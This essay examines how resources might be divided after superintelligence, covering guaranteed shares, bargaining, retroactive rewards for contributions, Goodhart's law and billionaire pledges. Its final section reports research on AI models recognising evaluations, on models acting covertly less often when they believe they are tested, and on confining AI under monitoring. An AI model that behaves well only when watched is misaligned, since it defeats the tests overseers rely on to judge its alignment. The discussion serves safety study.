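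In a world that rich, guaranteeing a share matters more than making it large. Suppose an extremely rich country could give everyone else an excellent life with 0.1% of its output. A firm commitment to give 0.1% would be far better for them than an even chance of 10% or nothing. The gamble would give them 50 times as much on average, but it would have a 50% chance of leaving them in poverty.

The same reasoning allows a combined rule. A society could reserve a small part of its resources for equal shares among living people and divide the rest by impartial value or by humanity's considered wishes. The table shows how this rule would divide the Sun's output.

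| Reserved for 8 billion people | Power for each person | Multiple of today's average use per person | Left for other ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | about 5 × 10¹¹ watts | about 200 million | 99.999% |
| 0.1% | about 5 × 10¹³ watts | about 20 billion | 99.9% |
| 1% | about 5 × 10¹⁴ watts | about 200 billion | 99% |

Even the smallest of these reserves would probably satisfy anyone who wanted a long and comfortable life. It would also remove most of the executive's reason to seize control. If the reserve gives her 99% of everything she wants, taking the rest isn't worth lowering the chance of a good outcome even from 81% to 80%.

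The remainder needn't all go to one purpose. Hubinger prefers to combine impartial value with past contributions, which would set some of it aside for people who had helped. Existing owners could also keep part of it if they wouldn't cooperate otherwise.

But a reserved share can satisfy only some wants. Bostrom and colleagues limit epsilon-magnanimity to values that have no direct opponents and compete with other values only for resources. A group that wants a nature park can have one while taking almost nothing from anyone else. No share is large enough to satisfy people who want nobody anywhere to eat meat, because they object to what others do with their own shares. Greater wealth may still help them. A government that cares only slightly about animals might ban factory farming once its citizens would lose almost nothing from the ban, and good artificial meat might remove the disagreement.

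### When both sides can always use more

A small reserve also fails to satisfy people with linear preferences. Suppose one movement wants as many happy lives as possible and another wants as many mathematical discoveries as possible. If the second movement receives 1% of the galaxy, it gets about 1% of what it wants. If its members think they have a 30% chance of taking everything by force, that offer gives them little reason to keep the peace.

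Linear preferences also remove the benefit of insurance. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought argues that the United States should be willing to share the gains from superintelligence with China, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. This is true for a country with satiable wants, but a country with linear preferences would value the two equally.

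Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that many groups may value resources linearly after superintelligence arrives, which would make it harder to find trades that benefit both sides. Such trades might still be possible, because two groups can both want more without wanting the same things.

They might, for instance, value different resources. Suppose there are 100 bright stars with few planets and 100 dim stars with many. The movement for happy lives mostly wants energy, so it gets 0.9% of what it wants from each bright star and 0.1% from each dim one. The mathematicians need matter to build enormous computers, so they get 0.3% from each bright star and 0.7% from each dim one. If each side takes half of each kind, both get 50% of what they want. If they trade until the movement has all the bright stars and the mathematicians have all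 the dim ones, the movement gets 90% and the mathematicians get 70%.

The two movements might also use the same resources for both purposes. A civilisation of happy mathematicians could produce 80% as many happy lives as one devoted only to happiness, and 70% as many discoveries as one devoted only to mathematics. Both movements would prefer this to dividing the galaxy in half.

Or one side could pay the other to give something up. Suppose the mathematicians run experiments on minds that suffer. The experiments add only 0.5% to what they achieve, but the other movement would give up 2% of its resources to end them. Both sides would be better off with any payment that adds more than 0.5% to what the mathematicians achieve and takes less than 2% of the other movement's resources. A minority that cared intensely about animals could protect them in this way from a majority that cared very little.

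In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, describes a disagreement where this kind of trade might work. Some people think a great future must remain recognisably human, while others hope for successors with radically different values. If the first group would be content to keep Earth and a few thousand nearby stars human, it could leave distant galaxies to the second. If it regards every galaxy without human values as wasted, the two sides would be dividing a fixed total. If it regards those galaxies as actively bad, it may demand something in return for every one it gives up.

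In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought considers the most likely route to a very good future to be that some people come to hold the right values and then trade or compromise with the rest. If such people owned 10% of all resources, they could buy distant galaxies from owners who had no use for them, and so do much more good than their initial share would allow.

Bargaining also allows threats. A group could commit to producing something others hate, such as vast numbers of suffering minds, unless the others gave it more resources. The others would then have to either reward the group's cruelty or risk it carrying out the threat.

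How much such a group could extract depends on what happens if talks fail. Arbital discusses Thomas Cederborg's objection to a proposal by Bostrom that would let a randomly chosen participant decide everything if the parties couldn't agree. Suppose 99% of people would create a future worth 1 to everyone else, while 1% sincerely want to create a hell worth −100. The lottery would be worth an average of 0.99 − 1.00, or −0.01, to the majority. An empty universe would be worth 0, so they would do better to give the 1% every star in exchange for a promise to create no hell.

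Yudkowsky accepted the objection as a decisive reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery. People who expected a lottery would also have a reason to adopt cruel aims beforehand, or to build AI systems with such aims, because this would improve their bargaining position. A firm ban on creating hells, whether or not the parties reached a deal, would remove that advantage.

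## Rewards for past contributions to a good outcome

Neither impartial value nor humanity's considered wishes would give anyone a larger share for having helped, but Hubinger's rule of past contributions would.

Suppose a researcher invents a test that shows whether an AI has aims its developers didn't intend. AI companies adopt the test, and the transition goes well. Twenty years later, judges who know how things turned out estimate how much her test helped, and society pays her accordingly, so nobody has to predict whether her idea will work.

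But Mara can't live on that reward for the next twenty years. She can sell it early through an impact certificate, which is a tradeable claim to the credit for a good deed. If a successful test would earn $10 million and has a 10% chance of success, her certificate is worth $1 million on average. An investor who wants compensation for the risk and the wait might give her $400,000 for it today. Mara keeps that money even if the test fails, and the investor takes the loss. If companies begin using the test and its chance of success rises to 50%, he can sell the certificate at a profit.

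Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares this to venture capital for charity. Investors buy shares in projects they expect to succeed, and altruistic funders buy the credit from them once a project has worked. Under Hubinger's rule, the final funder would be whoever controls resources after the transition, and they would need a reason to pay people whose help they no longer require.

### Where the idea came from

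In Astral Codex Ten's *Lewis Carroll Invented Retroactive Public Goods Funding In 1894*, Scott Alexander lists five independent inventions of the idea, starting with a New Zealand economist's "social impact bonds" in 1988. He then describes a much older version from a Lewis Carroll novel, in which a university examines its scholars after thirty or forty years and pays only those who still know enough. Until then, butchers and other tradesmen supply the scholars on credit and cut off anyone who seems to be growing too ignorant to pass. Like Mara's investor, the tradesmen bear the risk, so they have a reason to judge the scholars carefully.

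The AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced the certificates in *Certificates of impact* (2014). He proposed that anyone who does something good could issue a certificate for it, and that altruists should value owning the certificate as much as doing the deed. A philanthropist who would spend $100 to bring about some good would then pay $100 for the certificate from someone who had already done it. For example, investors might finance a malaria vaccine in return for part of the certificate, and sell their part to a philanthropist if the vaccine worked.

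He also acknowledged that certificates for equally valuable deeds would sell at the same price, so people who could do good cheaply, or who would have done it anyway, would receive more than they needed. Physicists whose ordinary work happened to advance cosmology could collect money from cosmology's funders without changing their work. A society that rewarded everyone who had helped with the transition would likewise spend some of its resources on people who had needed no incentive.

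The main argument for judging contributions afterwards is that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this argument in *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*. He would leave the judging to a "results oracle", which might at first be a panel of 20 to 50 experienced contributors. If the panel awarded $1 million to a project that had issued a million tokens, it would offer to buy any of them for $1. It could raise the offer later if the project turned out to matter more than it first seemed. Being able to raise the offer would be useful after the transition, since people might take decades to work out which contributions had made the difference. According to *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, 2026), several blockchain projects now fund work retroactively.

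The founders of a certificate platform called Impact Markets considered applying the idea to AI safety. In a comment in *Retroactive funding for alignment*, one of them suggested paying out if humanity survives the arrival of AGI, or survives a year with it. Funders could also form a chain, with one who looks a year ahead buying certificates and later selling them to another with a longer horizon. The founders spent about two years trying to start something like this, but they could no longer find final funders after FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to such causes.

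### Splitting the credit

Many people will have contributed to any good outcome, so judges need a way to divide the credit. Suppose Mara built her test with a colleague, Theo, that it was worth 100 units to the world, and that neither could have built it alone. One obvious measure is counterfactual credit, which Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines as follows:

credit = (value of the world with the person) − (value of the world without the person)

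Without Mara there would have been no test, so she gets credit for all 100 units. The same is true of Theo, so together they get credit for 200 units although they produced only 100.

This would distort a proportional division. If a third researcher, Ines, worked alone and also produced 100 units, all three would have equal credit, so Mara and Theo would together receive two thirds of the rewards for producing half of the good. A team of ten indispensable people that produced 100 units would together have ten times as much credit as Ines.

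Sempere prefers the Shapley value. To calculate it, judges imagine the contributors joining the project one at a time, note how much each adds, and average each contributor's amounts over every possible order. If Mara joins first, she adds nothing and Theo then adds 100. If Theo joins first, he adds nothing and Mara then adds 100. Each therefore averages 50, or half the credit, and Ines gets 100 for her own project.

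| How the 100 units came about | Counterfactual credit for each | Shapley credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| The project needed both researchers | 100 | 50 |
| Either could have done it alone | 0 | 50 |
| Each did a separate half | 50 | 50 |

In the second case, counterfactual credit fails in the opposite way, because nobody gets credit for a valuable result. Shapley credits always add up to the value produced, and people who contribute equally get equal credit. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, also titled *Shapley values*, mentions both properties and warns that people who rely on counterfactual credit can count the same impact twice.

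Shapley credit can reward people for duplicating work. Suppose Theo is certain to solve a problem worth 3 units, and Mara could also solve it alone. If she works on the same problem, her Shapley credit is 1.5. If she solves a different problem worth 1 unit, her credit is only 1, though the world gets 4 units instead of 3. Judges could avoid this by treating Theo's work as settled, so Mara would get no credit for repeating it. They would then have to decide who had committed to the problem first, and researchers might rush to announce projects just to claim them.

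Shapley credit also depends on what teams that never existed would have achieved. With two researchers, judges need to know only what each would have achieved alone. But twenty people can form about a million different groups, and thousands of people will have affected the transition. A superintelligence might estimate all this well, but people could hardly predict its estimates beforehand, which weakens the incentive to contribute.

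Teams could instead settle the shares themselves. Christiano suggests they divide a certificate the way members of a business divide its profits. Mara and Theo would probably agree on half each, since either could stop the project by leaving. Buterin points out that rival groups might still publish conflicting lists of who contributed to a project, and the panel would have to choose between them.

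### Why gambles can pay

Hubinger says that rewarding past contributions obviously creates the best incentives for people now. This is plausible, since the rule directly rewards what society wants. The rule could also withhold a fortune from people who got rich by making things worse. Some critics believe that the founders and early investors of leading AI companies have raised the risk of extinction. Dividing resources by prior control would make those people enormously rich, but under this rule a judge who agreed with the critics would give them no reward.

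A commenter on Hubinger's post calls the claim badly mistaken, because nobody can pay or withhold rewards if everyone is dead. Suppose someone must choose between two plans. Under plan A, there is a 10% chance that she saves the world and a 90% chance that everyone dies. Under plan B, there is a 15% chance that someone else saves the world and an 85% chance that everyone dies. If the person who saves the world receives R and everyone else receives r, her expected shares are:

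plan A: 0.10 × R

plan B: 0.15 × r

If she is selfish and her preferences are linear, she picks plan A whenever R is more than 1.5 times r, even though plan A lowers everyone's chance of survival by five percentage points. If R were 1,000 times r, she would accept a drop in that chance from 15% to just over 0.015% to be the one who succeeded.

Better judgement after the event wouldn't solve this. Suppose the judges could see exactly what would have happened if she had chosen plan B, and suppose the two plans' chances of success are independent. In 15% of the cases where plan A works, they would find that someone else would have saved the world anyway, and give her only r. In the other 85%, they would find that she did save everyone, and give her R. She would still prefer plan A if R were more than about 1.6 times r.

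Satiable preferences make the gamble much less attractive. If r gave her 99% of what she wanted and R gave her 99.9%, plan A would be worth about 0.10 to her and plan B about 0.15. The people most likely to choose plan A are therefore those who can always use more. The commenter expects them to be selfish, reckless and hungry for power, and to want things that most people don't.

Impact certificates have the same flaw even when the possible harm is far less severe than extinction. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) points out that the certificates of a disastrous project are worth nothing, just like those of a project that made no difference. If a project has a 10% chance of earning $1 million and a 90% chance of doing great harm, its certificates are worth about $100,000 today, even if every investor thinks nobody should start it. Betting against the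 project wouldn't lower the price, because anyone who sold the certificates for less than $100,000 would lose money on average.

Denis Drescher, replying for the Impact Markets team, argues that ordinary prizes also reward lucky gambles but don't routinely cause catastrophes. Anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already pay people for dangerous work. He adds that his team can hide certificates or shut down its marketplace. Ordinary companies face a similar problem, since their shareholders can lose no more than they invested even if the company does far more damage, and many people accept this because it encourages new ventures. These comparisons are reassuring about small prizes for ordinary projects, but much less so about a prize of whole galaxies for work that could kill everyone, because no prize committee has offered anything like it.

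### Rewarding what people could expect

The most direct fix is to reward an act for the good it could have been expected to do, regardless of what it actually did. Judges would see that plan A had lowered the chance of survival by five percentage points, so the woman who chose it would get only r even if she saved the world. Plan A would then be worth 0.10 × r to her and plan B 0.15 × r, so she would choose plan B. Society could still pay only if it survived, but acts that made survival less likely would no longer earn anything extra.

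Drescher's team proposes a version called attributed impact. A comment in *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* explains that a project's credit could never exceed the value that people in the market expected beforehand. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Its expected value is −35, so its certificates would be worthless even if it succeeded, and investors would have no reason to fund it.

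However, such a limit would underpay good long shots. A project with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, and no chance of doing harm, has an expected value of 10. If funders paid 10 when it worked and nothing when it failed, its backers would receive only 1 on average. To reward them fully, society would also have to pay 10 to each of the nine in ten such projects that fail.

This repair also gives up much of the advantage that Buterin saw in judging afterwards, because judges must work out how promising or dangerous an idea looked decades earlier as well as whether it proved useful. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* warns that hindsight makes a successful gamble look safer than it was. Some funders will also ignore the limit and pay for results they like. Investors need only one such buyer, so careful funders can't offset a careless one. If thousands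 of rich owners could each hand out rewards after the transition, one who admires daring rescues might be enough to make plan A attractive.

Judges would also have to decide whose expectations count. If they used each person's own beliefs, they would reward overconfidence, since someone who wrongly thought plan A was 90% likely to work would get more credit than someone who understood the danger. The commenter on Hubinger's post suggests using the expectations that a person's information and valid arguments would have justified. Courts do something similar when they ask whether a reasonable driver would have foreseen an accident, though they have far more experience with driving than anyone has with building superintelligence.

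### Limiting the largest rewards

Judges could apply a cap on rewards without reconstructing anyone's expectations. The same commenter suggests a fairly low cap, so that saving the world earns about as much as being among the most helpful 1% of people. If nobody could receive more than 1.5 times the ordinary share, plan A would never beat plan B. A cap of 1.1 times would stop selfish people from lowering the chance of survival from 15% to below about 13.6%, though particularly selfish people might still take smaller gambles.

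Caps this low would leave very little for rewards. Suppose society gave half of all resources to 8 billion people in equal shares, and divided another 1% among the 1,000 people who had helped most. Each of those 1,000 would receive about 160,000 times as much as an ordinary person, and someone with linear preferences would take extreme risks to join them. If their shares were capped at 1.5 times the ordinary one, their extra rewards would total only about 3 parts in 100 million of society's resources.

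A low cap would also discourage sacrifice. Suppose a selfish engineer could raise humanity's chance of survival from 15% to 16%, but only by doing work with a one in five chance of killing her first. If she refuses, her expected share is 0.15 × r. If she agrees and the cap is 1.1 times r, it is only 0.16 × 0.8 × 1.1 × r, or about 0.14 × r. To agree, she would need a reward of about 1.2 times r. But a cap that high would let others profit from cutting the chance of survival from 15% to just above 12.5%. No cap can both attract every worthwhile sacrifice and deter every harmful gamble, so a society that used one would have to rely partly on people who cared about others.

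### Taking something from the reckless

If people could lose money as well as gain it, they would have less reason to gamble. Commenters on *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* suggest that anyone who starts a project should deposit money that a funder could destroy if the project did harm. Another suggestion is to require insurance against the full cost of any harm. Suppose a project has an even chance of saving one life or killing two people. An insurer would charge for one expected death, while the founder could expect a reward for only half a life saved, so the project wouldn't be worth starting.

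Neither arrangement works against extinction, because an insurer can't pay out if everyone is dead, and someone who expects to die with everyone else won't be deterred by the threat of losing her deposit. A government could charge people for the risk in advance, but it would have to estimate the danger before anyone acted, which retroactive funding is supposed to avoid.

The commenter on Hubinger's post fears that perfect incentives would require terrible punishments after the transition for people who had been reckless with AI, because if nobody can do worse than receive nothing, ambitious people will try to have an enormous effect without caring enough whether it is good or bad. Another commenter replies that nobody should ever try to make someone's life as bad as possible. He suggests that everyone start with one full share and lose part of it according to the damage they do, but never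 fall below zero. For example, a person whose actions destroyed two thirds of all timelines (the different ways history could go from that point) would keep a third of her share in the timelines that survived.

This would work if survival depended on luck that varied from one timeline to another. Imagine a plan with a 20% chance of saving the world and an 80% chance of destroying it. If it worked in 20% of timelines, its author would keep a fifth of her share in the timelines where people survived. Her expected share would be 0.20 × 0.20, or 4% of the full amount, compared with 20% without deductions.

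But the first commenter points out that the uncertainty is usually about whether a method of training AI produces aligned systems, and the answer is much the same in every timeline. Her 20% then means roughly a 20% chance that the method works in 99% of timelines and an 80% chance that it fails in 99% of them. An engineer who is unsure of her bridge design is in a similar position, because if the design is bad, nearly every bridge built to it will fall.

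If people survive, the method was almost certainly a good one. The judges find that her plan destroyed only about 1% of timelines, so she keeps 99% of her share. Her expected share is about 0.20 × 0.99 × 0.99, or just under 20% of the full amount, which is almost what it would be without deductions. The deductions would be large in timelines where everyone survived despite a bad method, but those timelines are too rare to affect her choice much.

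The judges could treat failing to save the world as equivalent to destroying it, but then almost everyone would lose nearly everything. Or they could reduce her share for the 80% risk she knowingly took, even though her method turned out to be sound. That would deter her, but they would again have to judge her by what she had reason to believe beforehand.

### Whether benefactors would use the resources well

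Hubinger thinks this rule might lead to a moral catastrophe even if society could measure contributions perfectly, because the people who did the most good in the past may not go on doing good. Mara might be brilliant at testing AI systems but want to use a thousand galaxies only for statues of herself. Someone who helped only to earn the reward has given no sign that she will care about others once she has it.

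Gambling would make this worse. If selfish people are more likely to choose plan A, they will be overrepresented among those who save the world at great risk to everyone else. A society that rewarded actual results would then give the largest shares to some of the people least suited to control them.

Impact certificates could also let the reward go to someone other than the person who earned it. If Mara sold hers for $400,000 and the final reward was a galaxy, the galaxy would go to an investor whose only contribution was money. A billionaire could buy thousands of certificates from researchers who needed to pay rent, and the distribution of galaxies would come to resemble the earlier distribution of wealth. A society could pay certificate holders in money and keep control of the galaxies, but investors who wanted galaxies would then offer researchers less for their certificates.

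Society could also reward benefactors with things that don't give them power over others, such as honour, a very long life, or a say in which good causes receive help. These rewards would matter to Mara if she wanted to be comfortable and remembered, but they would offer little to someone who wanted to decide how whole galaxies are used.

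## Disputes over how to measure merit, fairness and alignment

To decide what Mara's test was worth, judges need something they can count, such as the number of companies that adopted it or the number of experts who praised it. Dividing the gains equally requires a headcount, and dividing them by prior control requires a record of who owns what. Before an AI can carry out humanity's considered wishes, people need convincing evidence that it is aligned, probably test scores. Each of these measures is a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly.

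Whether a division looks fair can depend on the proxy used to measure fairness. If Ana and Ben each get one galaxy but Ben's has ten times as many stars, Ben gets far more energy. A government that judged fairness by the Gini coefficient of personal wealth would record progress if a billionaire moved $9 billion of her $10 billion into a foundation, even if she ran it and still decided how to spend the money.

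### Why a larger prize makes a measure worse

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control people's behaviour. This is Goodhart's law, now better known in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from colonial Hanoi, where the French administration paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

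The size of the reward matters because cheating takes time and carries risk. Suppose faking a record of safety work would take $100,000 worth of time and risk. A $10,000 reward would not justify that, but a $10 million reward would, even with a one in fifty chance of success.

Cheating is only one of the problems with metrics. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four variants of Goodhart's law distinguished by the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The examples in the table apply these variants to rewards for safety work.

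| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy tracks the goal imperfectly | The researcher with the top score was good but also lucky |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | Ten papers a year suggest hard work, but 500 suggest a paper mill |
| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Good researchers attend conferences, but paying people to attend doesn't make them good |
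| Adversarial | People manipulate the proxy | Researchers agree to praise one another's work |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as seemingly the easiest to beat, because judges can correct for it. Suppose scores are the sum of merit and random error, and the two have equal variance among researchers. On average, half of anyone's lead over the average score then reflects merit, so judges should treat a lead of 4 points as a lead of 2. But the correction depends on how large the errors are, and a bigger prize can make them larger. If some researchers start spending heavily on publicity and others don't, the variance of the errors might rise to nine times that of merit, and only a tenth of a lead would reflect merit. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, since the proxy may work well and then suddenly fail.

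El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how badly a measure fails also depends on how common very large errors are. When such errors are common enough, pushing the measure higher can become useless for the real goal, or even harmful. For example, suppose 999 honest researchers have scores between 0 and 10 and one fraud has a score of 100. A society that rewards the top 100 scorers rewards 99 honest researchers along with the fraud, but one that gives a galaxy to the top scorer alone gives it to the fraud.

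### Effort moves to whatever earns the reward

A measure can also do damage even when it is accurate and everyone is honest. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. If the tasks compete for her time, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. Their example was teachers paid by test scores, who may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking in their students.

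Suppose Mara works 40 hours a week. She spends some hours inventing tests, which funders can count, and the rest checking whether her tests could mislead people, which funders can't see. Both kinds of work are essential, so the value of her week is the hours she spends inventing multiplied by the hours she spends checking. Without outside incentives, she divides her time equally because she cares about the result. If she moves one hour from checking to inventing, she loses satisfaction that she values at $2. She loses another $4 worth for the second hour, $6 for the third, and so on. Funders then offer a bonus for each hour of inventing.

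| Bonus per hour of inventing | Hours inventing | Hours checking | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $10 | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| $20 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

At $40 an hour, Mara looks twice as productive as before but achieves nothing. The bonus might also persuade her to work longer, but even a longer, 60-hour week spent entirely on inventing would be worth nothing.

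Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than any bonus when unmeasured work matters enough and the worker will do some of it anyway. An employer can also split the job, paying one person by results and another a salary for work that is hard to measure. This would help with Mara's checking, which a colleague could do. It would help less with restraint, such as not publishing a dangerous finding, because nobody else can make that decision for her.

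*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) mentions a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that the outcome can be catastrophic if an AI's goal leaves out some of what people care about and the AI uses resources as effectively as possible to pursue it.

### What Optimism's funding rounds found

Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, has run the largest trial of judging contributions afterwards. It pays people for work that has already benefited its users. The first round, in 2021, distributed $1 million. The second, in 2023, distributed 10 million of its own tokens, and the third, which ended in early 2024, distributed 30 million, then worth roughly $100 million.

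In the third round, fewer than 150 voters had to judge more than 600 projects. A project received money only if at least 17 of them voted on it, and the amount was based on the median of their suggestions. The median limited the effect of a few extreme votes, but the threshold favoured projects that voters had already heard of, and useful software could miss out because too few voters noticed it. Projects campaigned for attention, and voters complained that they couldn't examine so many applications properly.

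Optimism responded by narrowing what voters had to decide. Its fourth round, in 2024, distributed 10 million tokens among applications running on its network. Voters chose how much weight to give measures such as transactions, fees and user numbers, rather than judging projects one by one. Since one person can open thousands of accounts, some of these measures counted only accounts that seemed to belong to real people. In 2025 Optimism went further and had voters choose between algorithms that scored the projects.

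These changes reduced the advantage of fame, but they favoured work whose effects are easy to count. A popular trading application generates many transactions, whereas a clear tutorial or a warning that prevented a theft generates few or none. Optimism could run separate rounds for some of this less measurable work, but a society rewarding everyone who helped with the transition would need to compare all contributions on one scale.

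Collusion is harder to detect than voting for one's own project, since voters can trade favours in private, so conflict-of-interest rules like Optimism's catch it less easily. Some voting systems also let colluders greatly increase the votes their projects receive. Under quadratic voting, which many public-goods funds have tried, casting 10 votes for a project takes 100 credits and casting 7 takes 49. If two founders with 100 credits each support only their own projects, both projects get 10 votes. If each founder instead gives 7 votes to both projects, both get 14.

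Optimism could learn from its mistakes because it held another round within months, but judges who divided the galaxies only once would have no later round in which to correct theirs.

### AI 2040's share for altruists

AI 2040's supplement suggests giving a tenth of space resources to people who behaved altruistically, which would be a far bigger prize than any of Optimism's. Critics object that people could easily game this reward, and that it is too weak to stop them from accumulating wealth.

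The second objection holds only for some people. Suppose humanity can reach 10 billion galaxies, distributes 9 billion of them equally, and gives the last billion to the 80 million people it judges most altruistic. If galaxies sell for $10 million each, every altruist gets 12.5 extra galaxies worth $125 million, far more than a nurse could save. But 12.5 galaxies would hardly influence a founder who expects to buy 5,000, and the founder's conduct may affect the danger from AI much more than the nurse's. To offer each altruist 5,000 galaxies, society would have to limit the reward to 200,000 people, and people would have much more reason to cheat.

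The objection about gaming is harder to answer because altruism depends partly on motive. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 give away a tenth of their income out of kindness. Before anyone announces a reward, a donation is excellent evidence of altruism. If the prospect of a galaxy persuades 500 others to donate, only one donor in six is an altruist. The extra donations may still do a lot of good, so the reward could succeed as an incentive but fail to direct galaxies to altruists.

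Each way of measuring merit also favours some people over others. If judges count dollars given, people have a reason to accumulate a fortune first, which the reward was supposed to discourage. Relying on reputation favours people with publicists. A man who spends twenty years caring for his disabled brother may leave no record for judges to assess.

Judges could consider only what people did before July 2026, when AI 2040 appeared, because nobody was trying to earn this particular reward before then. This would avoid the problem of motive and tell the judges more about people's characters, but the reward would no longer encourage anyone to behave better in the years before the transition.

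### Whether a pledge predicts generosity

If a few people end up owning most of the galaxies, everyone else will depend on how those owners behave. When Scott Alexander jokes about owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, he assumes that Amodei's promise to give away 10% today is some evidence of how he would behave then. Alexander describes the promise, made through Giving What We Can, as covering Amodei's wealth, though the charity's standard pledge covers income. The difference matters for a founder, whose shares may gain billions in value without producing any income until she sells them.

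Amodei has since promised much more, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He has also said that he is uncomfortable with how much power is concentrating in AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Such statements are weak evidence of anyone's motives, because a person who wanted power would also have a reason to make them.

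The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, gives some idea of how often very rich people keep such promises. Its signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or when they die. The Institute for Policy Studies, in *New Report "Giving Pledge at 15" by the Charity Reform Initiative* (2025), found that only 8 of the 22 deceased signers had kept the pledge. Among the original American signers still alive, only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half. Thirty-two of the original signers were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had risen by 283%.

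The institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth and interprets these figures harshly. Living signers can still keep their promise through their wills, so they haven't broken it. The 283% figure leaves out anyone who stopped being a billionaire, including those who gave away most of their wealth. American share prices also rose by even more over the same fifteen years. The record of the dead signers is more troubling, though 22 people are a small sample.

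Chuck Collins, one of the report's co-authors, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the signers' wealth was growing faster than they were giving it away. This can happen even to a generous person. Suppose a founder has $10 billion that grows by 20% a year, and she gives away 5% of her wealth at the end of each year. After fifteen years she has donated about $26 billion and still owns about $71 billion. Investments may grow much faster than this after the transition, so a founder who plans to give eventually could hold most of the world's wealth in the meantime.

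The form of a gift matters as well as its size. About 80% of what the original signers gave went to private foundations, which a donor can continue to control.

People who never sign a pledge may also be generous. George Soros didn't sign, yet according to Fortune (2026) he has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett. Money already given away is better evidence of generosity than a promise. Chuck Feeney gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died.

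Even that record might not predict what someone would do with a thousand galaxies, since nobody has had a fortune large enough to make the rest of humanity powerless. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Billionaires today give while journalists, courts and voters watch them, and might behave differently once none of these groups could hold them accountable. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten raised this worry, and also asked what would happen if Amodei broke his pledge or if somebody else captured the wealth.

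Others replied that one generous owner could give everybody a paradise, and that even a vain one might do it for the status. This is a good argument if there are many owners. If each of 20 owners independently has a 30% chance of being generous, the chance that at least one is generous is about 99.9%, compared with 30% if a single owner takes everything. But a generous owner would also have to be strong enough to protect other people from the rest, and one commenter feared that the scrupulous would be at a disadvantage in such a contest. The argument also doesn't address Hubinger's worry that the owners might waste most of their galaxies.

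### Whether tests can show that an AI should judge

People might hope to avoid these disputes by letting an aligned AI decide who deserves what. They would then need to know that the AI was aligned, and the most obvious evidence is its behaviour in tests.

That evidence is weaker if the AI can tell when someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

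Awareness of being tested can also change what models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. In OpenAI's o3, covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But models behaved better when they believed they were being tested, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

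Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned. An aligned AI would pass every test, while a misaligned one would fail 1% of the tests it didn't recognise as tests and pass all the others. The table shows how likely people should think misalignment is after the AI has passed 1,000 tests.

| Tests a misaligned AI would recognise | Chance that it would pass all 1,000 | Remaining chance that the AI is misaligned |
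|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.004% | about 0.0005% |
| 90% | about 37% | about 4% |
| 99% | about 90% | about 9% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, people learn nothing from a perfect record. A model that recognises tests may still be aligned, just as an honest person may notice that they are sitting an exam. Testers can also examine how a model behaves in ordinary use, or study its internal workings for signs of its goals. But ordinary use never includes a chance to take control of the galaxies, which is the situation that matters most.

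*Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which AI systems spend about ten years confined to guarded data centres while systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do, so that people don't have to trust test scores at first. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned systems to learn how they behave. The hope is to eventually replace today's systems with AI whose alignment, or at least willingness to accept correction, people can prove mathematically. A proof would be better than any number of tests, but nobody yet knows how to produce one for such a system, or how to define "judges claims fairly" precisely enough to prove it.

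An AI could also be honest and obedient but bad at moral reasoning. It might accurately estimate how much Mara's test reduced the danger but judge poorly whether her motives should count. People can check its estimates against evidence, but they have no agreed answers for grading its moral judgement, so a high score might show only that it agreed with whoever wrote the questions.

### Making a measure harder to game

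Keeping the criteria secret prevents people from aiming at them, but it also prevents people from learning which conduct society wants and gives an enormous advantage to anyone who learns the criteria early. Society could instead choose the criteria after the transition. People who expected wise judges would then have a reason to do whatever they thought would really help, because they would have no specific metric to target. This depends on people trusting the judges, who could choose criteria that favored their own friends.

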